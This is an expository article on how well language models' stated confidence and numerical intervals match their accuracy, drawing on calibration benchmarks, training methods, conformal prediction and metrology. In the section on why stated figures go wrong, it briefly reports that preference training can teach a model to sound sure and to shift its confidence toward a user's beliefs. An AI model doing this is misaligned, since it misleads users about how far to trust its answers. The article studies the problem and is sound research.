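Model A, like the earlier example of a model that marks every answer 60%, is calibrated but uninformative. Model C is badly calibrated, but its figures separate right answers from wrong ones as well as B's do. Anyone who learns that C's "99%" answers are right 90% of the time and its "80%" answers 15% of the time can convert C's figures into B's. No similar conversion can make A's figures informative, yet A has a better Brier score than C.

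The reason is that the Brier score combines three things. If the answers fall into groups that share a stated figure p_g, and o_g is the share of right answers in each group and ō the share overall, then

B = Σ (n_g / N)(p_g − o_g)² − Σ (n_g / N)(o_g − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first sum is the calibration error. The second sum lowers the score, and it is larger when the stated confidences separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly. The last term depends only on the share of answers that are right. For model C, the three terms are 0.174, 0.135 and 0.240. A published Brier score gives only their combined value.

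ECE depends on the choice of bins, and chance inflates it when there are few questions. If a perfectly calibrated model answered 200 questions and its stated confidences were spread evenly over ten bins, its ECE would still average about 7 percentage points.

### ConfidenceBench

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published ConfidenceBench, a benchmark of 200 questions that are kept private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. A quarter of the questions test spatial reasoning, a quarter test exact arithmetic, and a quarter ask for a particular word from a well-known book. The rest are meant to be unknowable, such as what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times. One human volunteer answered every question once, with internet access and a minute per question.

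Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence gets an expected Brier score of 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103 and the worst 0.367. Five of the 15 did worse than the guesser. The last column below shows ō(1 − ō), the score each participant would have got by stating its own accuracy, ō, as its confidence in every answer.

| Participant | Right answers | Brier score | Score for a constant figure |
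|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Scoring worse than guessing is less serious than it sounds. Model A's score of 0.240 is also worse than the guesser's, although A is just as well calibrated and gives more than twice as many right answers. Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the guesser but still gained something from varying its stated confidence, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nothing from doing so. Only Flash-Lite did much worse than it would have with a constant figure.

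The three best participants look equal by Brier score, but for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro owed much of its score to answering more questions correctly, while the human tester knew less and made up for it with more informative confidence figures. This volunteer was the only person in the comparison. Also, the published accuracies for the four types of question average 66%, which does not match the overall figure of 70.5%.

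ffrench-Constant and colleagues give the two leading scores as 0.103 ± 0.006 and 0.103 ± 0.012. These ranges are standard deviations over three runs of the same questions. They describe repeatability, and they leave out the uncertainty that comes from having chosen these 200 questions and no others. The human tester's 0.105 is therefore no real defeat.

More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 on its low setting to 0.117 on the standard one, then worsened slightly to 0.121 on high. Flash-Lite did worse than both older Gemini models in the test, so newer models were not always better. The stronger models were underconfident on the "unknowable" questions. They stated about 25% confidence but were right considerably more often, which suggests that those questions contained clues to their answers.

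The mix of questions probably makes the task easier than everyday use. A good part of a model's score comes from stating high confidence on arithmetic and low confidence on questions it can't answer, such as the colour of a kiosk. Most questions that people ask a chatbot don't fall into such distinct types.

### Hard and easy questions

In May 2026, Michael and colleagues reported on 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They had preregistered the study, publishing their analysis plan beforehand. Across all questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the logic questions, where they got 59% right, but nearly all of them were underconfident on school-level science and reading comprehension.

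Logic and science questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that changes only the difficulty. The test gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model gives a guess of the age at death and the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the actual probability. LifeEval therefore has a reference value for the probability itself, whereas most tests can only mark an answer right or wrong. This makes it closer to a laboratory checking an instrument against a standard.

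When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The most likely explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

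The models differed greatly in how far they lowered their confidence as the questions became harder. Michael and colleagues calculated how much overconfidence grew with difficulty, where 0 means that confidence fell in step with accuracy and 1 means that it didn't change. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, scored 0.996. Its stated confidence averaged about 80%, and it was right about 53% of the time. The average score was 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. The reasoning models' average confidence of 53.5% almost matched their accuracy of 54.2%. Some of them may have seen the life tables in training, which would help on this test and not on others.

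### Evidence on newer models

The models in both studies had successors by late 2026, and developers do not routinely publish calibration figures for new releases. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the technical reports and model cards of nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of benchmarks but none on calibration. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's report on the much older GPT-4 did include calibration results.

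Some figures for newer models concern abstention, a form of stated confidence with only two levels, in which the model either answers or says that it doesn't know. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 came first for accuracy. *Behold Mythos!* reports that it came only 15th on a measure of how well models avoid giving a wrong answer when they could admit ignorance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a similar trade-off. On factual questions, without access to outside sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars.

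These results show that a model can gain knowledge without getting better at declining to answer. They don't show whether 90% means 90%.

### Why the stated figure goes wrong

Training is part of the explanation. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further on human preferences, rewarding the kinds of replies that people chose over others. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this later training and worse calibrated afterwards, even when their accuracy improves. Michael and colleagues suggest this could be because, if people prefer replies that sound sure, the training rewards sounding sure whether or not the answer is right. The later training can also teach a model to adjust its confidence to a user's beliefs. Models that have had this training also express more confidence in an answer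 presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

For models trained on preferences, stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities. In the three models where Michael and colleagues could compare the two, the errors were similar, though often slightly lower for stated confidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a 2025 argument by Adam Kalai and colleagues that test scoring also encourages models to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so a developer who wants a high score should train the model always to guess. If the benchmark deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and answering would raise the expected score only when the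 chance of being right was above 50%.

Models also contain information about their likely accuracy that their stated confidence does not reflect. In March 2026 Miao and Ungar examined three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. They had a model answer each question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They fitted a probe, a simple formula that predicts this share from the model's internal values before it begins to answer. In one layer of the Qwen model, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. Another probe predicted the confidence that the model would state. The two probes used almost unrelated combinations of the internal values, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same combination and 0 no overlap.

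*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B, an even smaller model. The model gave its highest confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, of which 57% were right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.55, hardly better than chance, while the best probe of its internal values reached 0.84.

An outsider can predict accuracy from a pattern in the model's internal values, after fitting a formula to many answers already marked right or wrong. Miao and Ungar draw the stronger conclusion that the model contains the right information and fails to report it. Nobody has shown that the model contains a finished estimate, and both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones.

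Miao and Ungar also found that when a single prompt asked for both confidence and a solution, the internal patterns for high confidence and high accuracy pointed in opposite directions. They attribute this to interference from reasoning, but the prompt asked for the confidence figure before the solution. In the two larger comparisons, where models could reason before giving a figure, the models that did more reasoning generally had better-calibrated confidence.

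### Training and steering

Miao and Ungar used the internal pattern to correct the stated figure. For each question, the probe estimated the chance of success, and they adjusted this estimate using questions with known results. In a separate run, they added a fixed pattern to the model's internal values while it was stating its confidence, strongly enough to move the figure to the probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for the Llama model, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. Each figure was an average over 50 replies. The method makes the model state the probe's estimate, so a developer with access to the internal values could print that estimate directly instead.

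Other researchers train the model itself. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many replies and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. One such method adds a Brier penalty to the usual reward for a right answer:

R = y − (p − y)²

A right answer marked 100% earns 1, a wrong answer marked 0% earns 0, and a wrong answer marked 100% earns −1.

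Training with the Brier penalty works less well than one might hope, because the model learns only from the confidence figures it happens to produce. Wang and colleagues found that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, even though many of the answers were wrong. Training could therefore seldom reward low figures. After this training, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

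Their remedy, CalibSFT, shows the model examples of the full range of confidence figures before reinforcement learning begins. The model attempts each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each reply is halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's result (100% if correct, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, correct replies get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. Wang and colleagues use equal numbers of examples for each target, and the model learns reasoning only from correct replies. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, trained on mathematics and tested on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions.

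| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 34.4 | 0.72 | 46.9 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 31.5 | 0.73 | 51.5 | 0.64 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 14.5 | 0.82 | 31.2 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then Brier penalty | 8.6 | 0.86 | 18.2 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT lowered the ECE and raised the AUROC with all five reinforcement learning methods Wang and colleagues tried, without reducing average accuracy. But in every case the model was worse calibrated outside mathematics than within it. Rewarding only correctness made calibration outside mathematics worse than in the released model.

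Cacioli's experiment shows how easily such training goes wrong. Following the preregistered plan, Cacioli first trained Gemma only on questions that it usually got right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. Nearly all the confidence targets were therefore high, and the model learned to state high confidence regardless. AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51, and accuracy dropped by 7.6 points. Cacioli then departed from the plan and added the questions that the model usually got wrong. AUROC rose to 0.77, but accuracy still dropped by 7.5 points, and the model stated either 5% or 95% confidence for almost every answer. When Cacioli shuffled the targets at random among the questions, AUROC stayed at chance, so the gain came from the targets.

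Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, studied a different goal, faithful calibration, which means that the firmness of a model's wording matches the consistency of its answers. If a model writes that someone was "possibly" born in 1961, and about half of 20 further replies to the same question support the claim, the hedge is faithful. The 16 models tested mostly did badly. Prompts that told the models to reflect on their own certainty improved the faithfulness score by up to 61%. Existing methods for matching confidence to accuracy sometimes made faithfulness worse.

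The two goals can conflict. Faithfulness describes what laboratories call repeatability, so a model that repeats the same false claim in all 20 replies is perfectly faithful if it states the claim without hedging.

### Correcting the figure against outcomes

A thermometer does not estimate its own uncertainty; the laboratory estimated the ±0.09 °C for the water bath. Some digital instruments come with an accuracy figure, which their makers worked out by comparison with a standard. A model that writes "90%" does so without a known answer to compare its own with. If it has been through training like that of Wang and colleagues, its figures draw on many past comparisons with known answers. They are then more like a factory specification, which holds for conditions like those in the factory.

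A developer can treat the stated figure as a raw reading and correct it against outcomes, as in the earlier example of answers marked 90%. Cacioli's retrained model gave a stated confidence of 95% for about 500 answers, and 77% of those were right. Of a similar number marked 5%, 22% were right. A developer could therefore replace "95%" with 77% and "5%" with 22%. The standard uncertainty of the first correction is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 500), or 1.9 percentage points, so the developer could report 77% ± 4% with k = 2. As with a benchmark score, the ±4% does not apply to any single answer.

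Correcting a model's stated confidence is sound practice, and it answers the objection that a model cannot certify itself. It also makes overconfidence a much smaller problem than headlines suggest, because a constant bias is the easiest kind to remove. But a correction cannot add information, and one that preserves the order of the confidence figures leaves the AUROC unchanged. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found almost no relation between stated confidence and accuracy, so a correction would move nearly all its figures close to 55%. Its Brier score would improve from 0.367 to about 0.25, but users could not tell from the figures which answers to check.

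A correction can also be right on average but wrong for a particular user. In LifeEval, Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% confidence however hard the question was, so a developer who pooled all the questions would correct that figure to 53%. Users would then see 53% whether they needed the age at death to within a year, where the real chance of a correct answer was about 10%, or to within 20 years, where it was about 92%. Separate corrections for each margin would solve the problem here because the margin is part of the question, but for most questions nobody knows the difficulty beforehand.

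A correction that fits one subject can also fail on another. The released version of Qwen3-8B was right on 59% of the mathematics problems and 45% of the other questions. If its calibration errors were all overconfidence, as the figures suggest, its average stated confidence was between 92% and 94% on both sets. Subtracting 34 points would correct the average for mathematics but leave the model about 13 points too confident on the other questions. A new prompt can also shift the figures, as the 11 notes of Miao and Ungar did, and so can a new version of the model. No correction can be calculated where nobody can mark the answers right or wrong, as with much open-ended advice.

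Laboratory instruments have limits of this kind too, but some are easier to notice. If a thermometer's calibration certificate covers 0 °C to 50 °C and the thermometer shows 80 °C, the user can tell from the reading that the correction may not apply. When a model states 90% confidence, the user can't tell from that figure whether the question resembles those in the developer's test.

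## Coverage intervals

When the answer is a number, a model can state a range around it, as the laboratory did for its water bath. If a model states with 90% confidence that ethanol boils between 76 °C and 80 °C, anyone with a table of boiling points can check the range. Checking many such answers shows how often the ranges contain the correct value. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models' ranges did so much less often than stated. A statistical method called conformal prediction can widen the ranges until they contain the correct value at the stated rate, but only on average, and only for questions like those already checked.

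### Four intervals from one set of measurements

JCGM defines a coverage interval as one that contains the true value of the measurand "with a stated probability, based on the information available". The interval need not be centred on the measured value. JCGM advises against calling it a "confidence interval" because statisticians use that term for a different concept.

Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo (2021), in *Coverage Intervals*, calculated the main statistical intervals from a single set of iron ore measurements. NIST sells the powdered ore in 100 g bottles so that laboratories can check their methods against it. Sixteen measurements on eight bottles gave a mean iron content of 67.10% and a standard deviation of 0.47.

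| Interval | What it should contain | Range (% iron) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval, 95% | Mean iron content of all the bottles | 66.85 to 67.35 |
| Credible interval, 95% | Mean iron content of all the bottles | 66.86 to 67.35 |
| Prediction interval, 95% | Iron content of one further bottle | 66.07 to 68.14 |
| Tolerance interval, 95% confidence | Iron content of 90% of the bottles | 65.95 to 68.25 |

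If someone repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean. For a 95% credible interval, the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values before seeing the data, and updates it with Bayes' theorem. The interval contains 95% of the updated probability. The two intervals are almost identical here because the prior was vague.

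The prediction interval is about four times as wide as the confidence interval because a single bottle's result varies more than an average does. Its half-width is 2.131 × 0.47 × √(1 + 1/16), whereas the confidence interval's is 2.131 × 0.47/√16. Applying the confidence interval to a single bottle would be the same mistake as applying a benchmark's ±2.5% to a single answer.

For these data, the GUM's coverage interval has the same endpoints as the confidence interval. But Stoudt and colleagues point out that the GUM treats it more like a credible or tolerance interval, as a range that holds most of the values one could reasonably attribute to the measurand.

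### Degree of belief or long-run frequency

Metrologists have argued for years about what the 95% in a 95% coverage interval means. *On the meaning of coverage probabilities* (2009) describes two views. The first is that the probability should match the proportion of independent intervals, calculated over time, that contain their measurands. The second, which the article supports, is that it is a degree of belief that this particular interval contains the unknown value.

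Willink and White, in *Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis*, defend interpreting coverage as a frequency. In their example, a manufacturer sells biscuits in 200 g packets and sets the minimum accepted scale reading slightly above 200 g to allow for measurement error. If the stated uncertainty is too small, the manufacturer risks prosecution for selling underweight packets, and if it is too large, the manufacturer gives away extra biscuits in every packet. Only the actual size of the errors matters to the manufacturer. Willink and White also object that a credible interval depends on a prior, and that two competent scientists may choose different priors.

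The case for treating probability as belief is that readers want to know how likely a particular range is to contain the true value. Ethanol's boiling point doesn't vary, so a stated range of "76 °C to 80 °C" either contains it or doesn't, and a strict frequentist can attach a probability only to the procedure that produced the range. According to *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024), many consider a Bayesian framework preferable in metrology because uncertainty there expresses belief. JCGM plans a part of the GUM on Bayesian methods.

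The two readings lead to different intervals when the analyst knows something that the standard procedure does not use. Mana and Palmisano (2014), in *Interval estimations in metrology*, studied quantities that cannot be negative. Suppose a laboratory measures a contaminant with a standard uncertainty of 1 µg/L and, after subtracting the background, gets −1.5 µg/L. The usual 68% confidence interval runs from −2.5 to −0.5 µg/L. This interval cannot contain the true concentration, even though 68% of the intervals produced by the same procedure do. A credible interval based on a prior that treats all positive values as equally likely contains only positive values, but it can miss the true value too often. If the true concentration is 0.1 µg/L and the laboratory repeats the measurement many times, the central 68% credible intervals contain it only about 9% of the time.

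Mana and Palmisano conclude that confidence intervals contain the true value at their stated rate when the true value stays fixed and the readings vary, while credible intervals do so when the reading stays fixed and the true value varies as the prior describes.

Tests of language models use many questions with different true values, and on these tests people who treat probability as belief can largely agree with people who treat it as frequency. Someone who gives each of 1,000 intervals a 95% probability of containing the true value must expect 950 of them to do so, because the expected number is the sum of the probabilities. If only 650 do, the stated probabilities were wrong as frequencies and also poor as beliefs. The two groups disagree again when a user applies the result to one answer, because the user must judge that the question is typical of those in the test.

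### FermiEval

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, October 2025) introduced FermiEval, a test built on Fermi questions, which ask for an estimate to the nearest power of ten. The questions come from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, and one asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The model replies with two whole numbers, L and U, to state that the answer lies between 10^L and 10^U with a requested probability. The evaluation used 500 test questions, and the main models were small, cheap ones of the time, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

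On average, 99% intervals contained the reference answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly helped, as the second column shows for GPT-4o mini.

| Requested level | Observed coverage, written intervals | Coverage predicted from a 65% slice | Observed coverage, intervals from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 59% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 62% | 89% |
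| 99% | 64% | 64% | 90% |

With 500 questions, each observed figure has a standard uncertainty of about 2 percentage points, so the small ups and downs in the second column may be due to chance.

Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that the flat line comes from what they call the perception tunnel. In their account, the model's information implies a probability distribution over the possible answers, but each reply uses only a slice of it and treats that slice as the whole distribution. The slice always holds a fixed share β of the probability, and its position varies at random from reply to reply. A requested 99% interval then contains 99% of the slice, so its coverage is 0.99 × β, and no requested interval can have coverage above β. The third column of the table applies this with β = 0.65.

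The hypothesis also suggests a remedy. For a 90% interval, a developer would ask the same question many times, then use the 5th percentile of the lower ends as the lower limit and the 95th percentile of the upper ends as the upper limit. If the assumptions hold, these converge on the correct limits whatever β is.

The token probabilities offer some support for this explanation. For each question, Epstein and colleagues took the probabilities that GPT-4o mini gave to different whole numbers and selected the most probable numbers until their combined probability passed the requested level. The resulting intervals contained the correct answer much more often than the written ones, so the model's probabilities were more spread out than its text suggested. But a simpler explanation also fits the flat line. The model may write a range of a familiar width largely regardless of the requested percentage.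 And if the whole distribution is in the wrong place, recovering its tails will not fix the interval.

The reference answers may also be wrong. Pennsylvania covers about 1.19 × 10¹¹ m² and a penny about 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ m², so covering the state takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ pennies, but the answer key gives 10¹³. A model that gave a narrow interval around the correct value would have been marked wrong. One example doesn't show how common such mistakes are, but each one can make a model look more overconfident than it is.

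### Tests of stronger models

Two studies from April 2026 tested larger models. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models 1,000 questions from news articles, with numerical answers dated between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 earlier articles before giving a 90% interval. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest observed coverage at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest at 61.5%. The standard uncertainty of these figures is between 1 and 2 points, so the shortfall from 90% is real, but the order of Grok 4 and GPT-5.4 could be due to chance.

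Unlike GPT-4o mini, these models responded to the requested level. Three of them gave wider intervals when the request rose from 80% to 90% and 95%, but not wide enough, and the gap between requested and actual coverage grew with the level. When the prompt named no level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68.2%. Models also tended to give wider intervals where their estimates were further off. Flat coverage is therefore not common to all language models, although every model tested was overconfident.

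Coverage fell as the answers got larger. Most models exceeded 80% for answers between 1 and 10, but most were below 65% for answers above 100,000. Coverage also fell from about 86% when a model searched once to 65% when it searched five times, which Qin and Andriushchenko attribute to harder questions needing more searches. Some of the easy questions required little forecasting. One published example asks how much climate finance developed countries had agreed to provide by 2035, which negotiators had settled in November 2024. Coverage on questions that are still open may therefore be lower than the headline figures.

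In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) found far worse coverage. They asked 11 models for 400 population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious, each with a 95% interval. Coverage ranged from 9% to 44%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%. More reasoning produced wider intervals but no significant gain in coverage.

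The wording of the request may explain part of this. Hobor and colleagues wanted credible intervals that express the model's own uncertainty, but in their sample prompt they asked for "a 95% confidence interval". For a survey percentage, that term usually refers to sampling error. With 10,000 respondents and a result of 30%, the confidence interval is less than ±1 point, even if the model knows little about the result. A model that interpreted the request this way would give narrow intervals that often miss the true value. Hobor and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but asking for a range "that you think has a 95% chance of containing the true value" would remove the ambiguity.

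### Split conformal prediction

Laboratories calculate uncertainty from an equation, but nobody has an equation like that for a language model's answers. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, estimates uncertainty from past errors instead. The simplest version is called "split" because it measures errors on cases kept separate from those used to build the model.

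Suppose a developer asks a model for the boiling points of 19 solvents and compares the answers with a handbook. Each case gets an error score, here the absolute difference between the model's answer and the handbook value:

sᵢ = |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

The developer sorts the 19 scores from smallest to largest. A user then asks about a 20th solvent. If nothing distinguishes this solvent from the other 19 except that its correct answer is still unknown, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest of the developer's 19 scores is therefore 18/20, or 90%. If that 18th score is 4 °C and the model answers 78 °C, the developer reports 78 °C ± 4 °C as a 90% interval.

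For n past cases and a permitted failure rate α, the developer uses the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. A 99% interval from 19 cases would need the 20th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the interval would have to be infinitely wide. A finite 99% interval requires at least 99 cases, and 9 are enough for a 90% interval. The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model. A bad model simply gets wide intervals.

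The 90% is an average over random draws of both the 19 past cases and the new one. Stoudt and colleagues apply the same reasoning about slots to simulated measurements, using an example with seven values and eight slots. Before the seven values are drawn, a new value has a 12.5% chance of landing in each slot. For the seven values they drew, the true probabilities ranged from 1.3% to 27.8%. In the solvent example, there is about an 8% chance that the ±4 °C interval covers fewer than 80% of future solvents. With 999 past cases, the true coverage would usually be within 2 percentage points of 90%.

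Developers can choose other error scores. Epstein and colleagues started from the interval that the model wrote and measured how far the reference answer lay outside it:

s = max(L − y, y − U)

They then moved both ends of every interval outward by the same chosen score. Hobor and colleagues divided each error by the width of the model's own interval, so wider intervals grew more. Both methods brought coverage close to the target in most cases.

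Intervals can reach the target coverage and still not be useful. Epstein and colleagues also used the Winkler score, where lower is better, which adds the width of an interval to a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which it misses. At 99%, each power of ten by which an interval misses adds 200 to the score. Conformal prediction improved GPT-4o mini's average score at this level from 238 to 109, which is still poor. Because few misses remain, a score that high means that either the corrected intervals span dozens of powers of ten or the remaining misses are enormous.

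Widening an interval can also hide a systematic effect that a laboratory would correct. On questions about American health data, the models in Hobor and colleagues' study tended to guess low, with a median estimate of 18.0% against a median true value of 40.3%. The study's conformal intervals stayed centred on the uncorrected estimates, so they had to be wide enough to include the bias.

### When the new question is different

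The derivation depends on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 20 cases was equally likely beforehand. Random draws from the same pool satisfy this, but a developer's test set and the questions users later type generally don't come from one pool.

For instance, the 19 solvents might all be common ones whose boiling points appear in thousands of documents. A chemist is more likely to ask the model about an obscure compound, for which the errors are larger, and the ±4 °C interval will then miss the true boiling point more than 10% of the time. Test questions also need known answers, while people often ask a model because they could not find the answer elsewhere. Changes to the model also break the assumption.

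If the developer knows how the users' questions differ from the test questions, a weighted version of the method can help. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to give more weight to test questions that resemble the users' questions. If obscure compounds make up a tenth of the test set and half of the users' questions, each test question about them counts for more. The weighted version requires a good estimate of both proportions, and it cannot make up for a kind of question that the test set lacks.

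Mistakes in the reference answers, such as the 10¹³ pennies, also affect the coverage guarantee, and adding more cases from the same answer key will not reveal them.

### What the average hides

Even with perfect exchangeability, a 90% guarantee applies to all questions taken together. Suppose four fifths of the questions are easy and the intervals always hold for them, while for the remaining fifth they hold half the time:

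0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

The developer has delivered the promised coverage, but an interval for a hard question has a 50% chance of missing the correct answer. If half of another group's requests are hard questions, overall coverage for that group is 75%.

As with corrections to stated confidence, a developer who can tell the groups apart beforehand can calibrate each on its own past cases. Easy questions then get narrower intervals, hard questions get wider ones, and both groups reach 90% coverage. At the 99% level, each group needs at least 99 cases, so a developer who calibrates 50 subjects separately needs at least 4,950 questions with known answers.

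This guarantee can't be extended to every individual question without further assumptions. Lei and Wasserman proved in 2014 that if cases differ along a continuous scale, any method that guarantees coverage at every point on the scale, whatever the distribution of the data, must produce intervals of infinite average width. Intuitively, no past case is exactly like the new one, so the new error could be any size. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès proposed a compromise in 2023. The developer lists the groups that matter, which may overlap, such as "chemistry", "long questions" and "questions about rare compounds", and the method guarantees the target coverage for each group on the list, but not for other groups.

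### Sets of possible answers

For names, conformal prediction produces prediction sets like the doctor's "eczema or psoriasis". The model gave eczema a probability of 0.7, psoriasis 0.2 and ringworm 0.1. The error score of a past case is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. If the 18th smallest of 19 scores is 0.85, the developer includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15, which gives "eczema or psoriasis". Over many patients, at least 90% of such sets should contain the correct diagnosis. If the score were 0.95, the set would include all three diagnoses, which would reflect the model's uncertainty but give the doctor no new information.

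Hobor and colleagues cite two earlier studies of this approach. Kumar and colleagues applied it to multiple-choice questions and found that the size of the set was strongly related to accuracy, so a large set is a warning that the model may be wrong. Su and colleagues adapted it to models whose providers don't disclose token probabilities, using repeated sampling instead.

Open questions have no fixed list of answers to choose from. Quach and colleagues proposed in 2023 to sample answers one at a time, discard poor or repeated ones, and stop according to a rule calibrated on past cases. The resulting set should contain at least one acceptable answer with the chosen probability. If the model fails to produce an acceptable answer to 15% of questions however often it tries, the method cannot reach 90% coverage. The user also has to pick the right answer from the set, which requires some of the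 knowledge they were asking for.

### Dropping doubtful claims

For a longer text, Mohri and Hashimoto proposed in 2024 to delete claims until what remains is likely to be entirely true. In the case of the patient's paragraph about eczema, the method works as follows:

1. The developer collects past replies, splits each into single claims and has people mark every claim as true or false.
2. Each claim gets a support score, such as the share of repeated replies that agree with it.
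3. For each past reply, the developer notes the highest support score of any false claim. Deleting everything up to that score would have removed all the errors.
4. With 19 past replies and a target of 90%, the developer takes the 18th smallest of these values as the threshold.
5. The program deletes every claim in the new reply whose support score doesn't exceed the threshold.

Under the same assumption of exchangeability, there is at least a 90% probability that the remaining text contains no false claims. This guarantee covers the whole text. For twelve claims with independent errors, it corresponds to a 99.1% chance that each claim is true.

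The program can also delete true claims. A single false claim that the model repeats in nearly every reply raises the value for any reply containing it close to the maximum. If more than a tenth of past replies contain such a claim, the threshold rises so high that the program deletes most of the true claims. Mohri and Hashimoto reported guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping the majority of the original output. In 2025, Rubin-Toles and colleagues adapted the method to mathematical reasoning, where a step makes sense only if the steps it depends on remain. They reached 90% while keeping at least 80% of the claims.

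Such percentages count all claims equally, regardless of their importance. A reply with every claim removed contains no errors, so it meets the guarantee. Specific statements are often where repeated replies disagree, but they may also be the most useful. For instance, deleting the warning about steroid creams and ringworm would make the patient's paragraph more dangerous without making any sentence false.

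Cherian, Gibbs and Candès addressed both the lost content and the weakness of average guarantees in 2024. Their method adjusts the guarantee to the question, keeping more of the text and lowering the guaranteed probability when a 90% target would delete nearly everything. They also trained the claim scoring to remove fewer true claims, and tested the method on biographies and medical questions. With this method, a patient might receive eight claims with a 70% chance that all are true, instead of the two that a fixed 90% target would have left. Which answer is better depends on how the patient intends to use it.

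## The record of stated uncertainties in science

Language models' intervals miss the right answer more often than they should. Laboratories are the obvious standard of comparison, but their intervals can also miss more often than stated. Scientists have measured some quantities many times with steadily better equipment, so we can check the earlier intervals against the later values.

### Physical constants

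In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2002, first published in 1986), Henrion and Fischhoff compared old values of constants and particle properties with much more accurate later ones. They counted a surprise whenever the new value was more than 2.3 old standard uncertainties from the old value. If errors are normally distributed and the stated uncertainties are correct, this should happen in 2% of cases, so their "surprise index" is the share of new values that fall outside the old values' 98% intervals. For the water bath at 20.20 °C, with a standard uncertainty of 0.045 °C, a much more accurate later reading of 20.31 °C would count as a surprise.

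According to the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside their 98% intervals, which is about 21 misses instead of the expected 6. In seven smaller sets of 14 to 40 estimates, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. A single miss in a set of 14 adds 7 percentage points, so the extremes are unreliable, but all eight sets had more misses than the expected 2%. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) summarises the range as about 10% to 40%.

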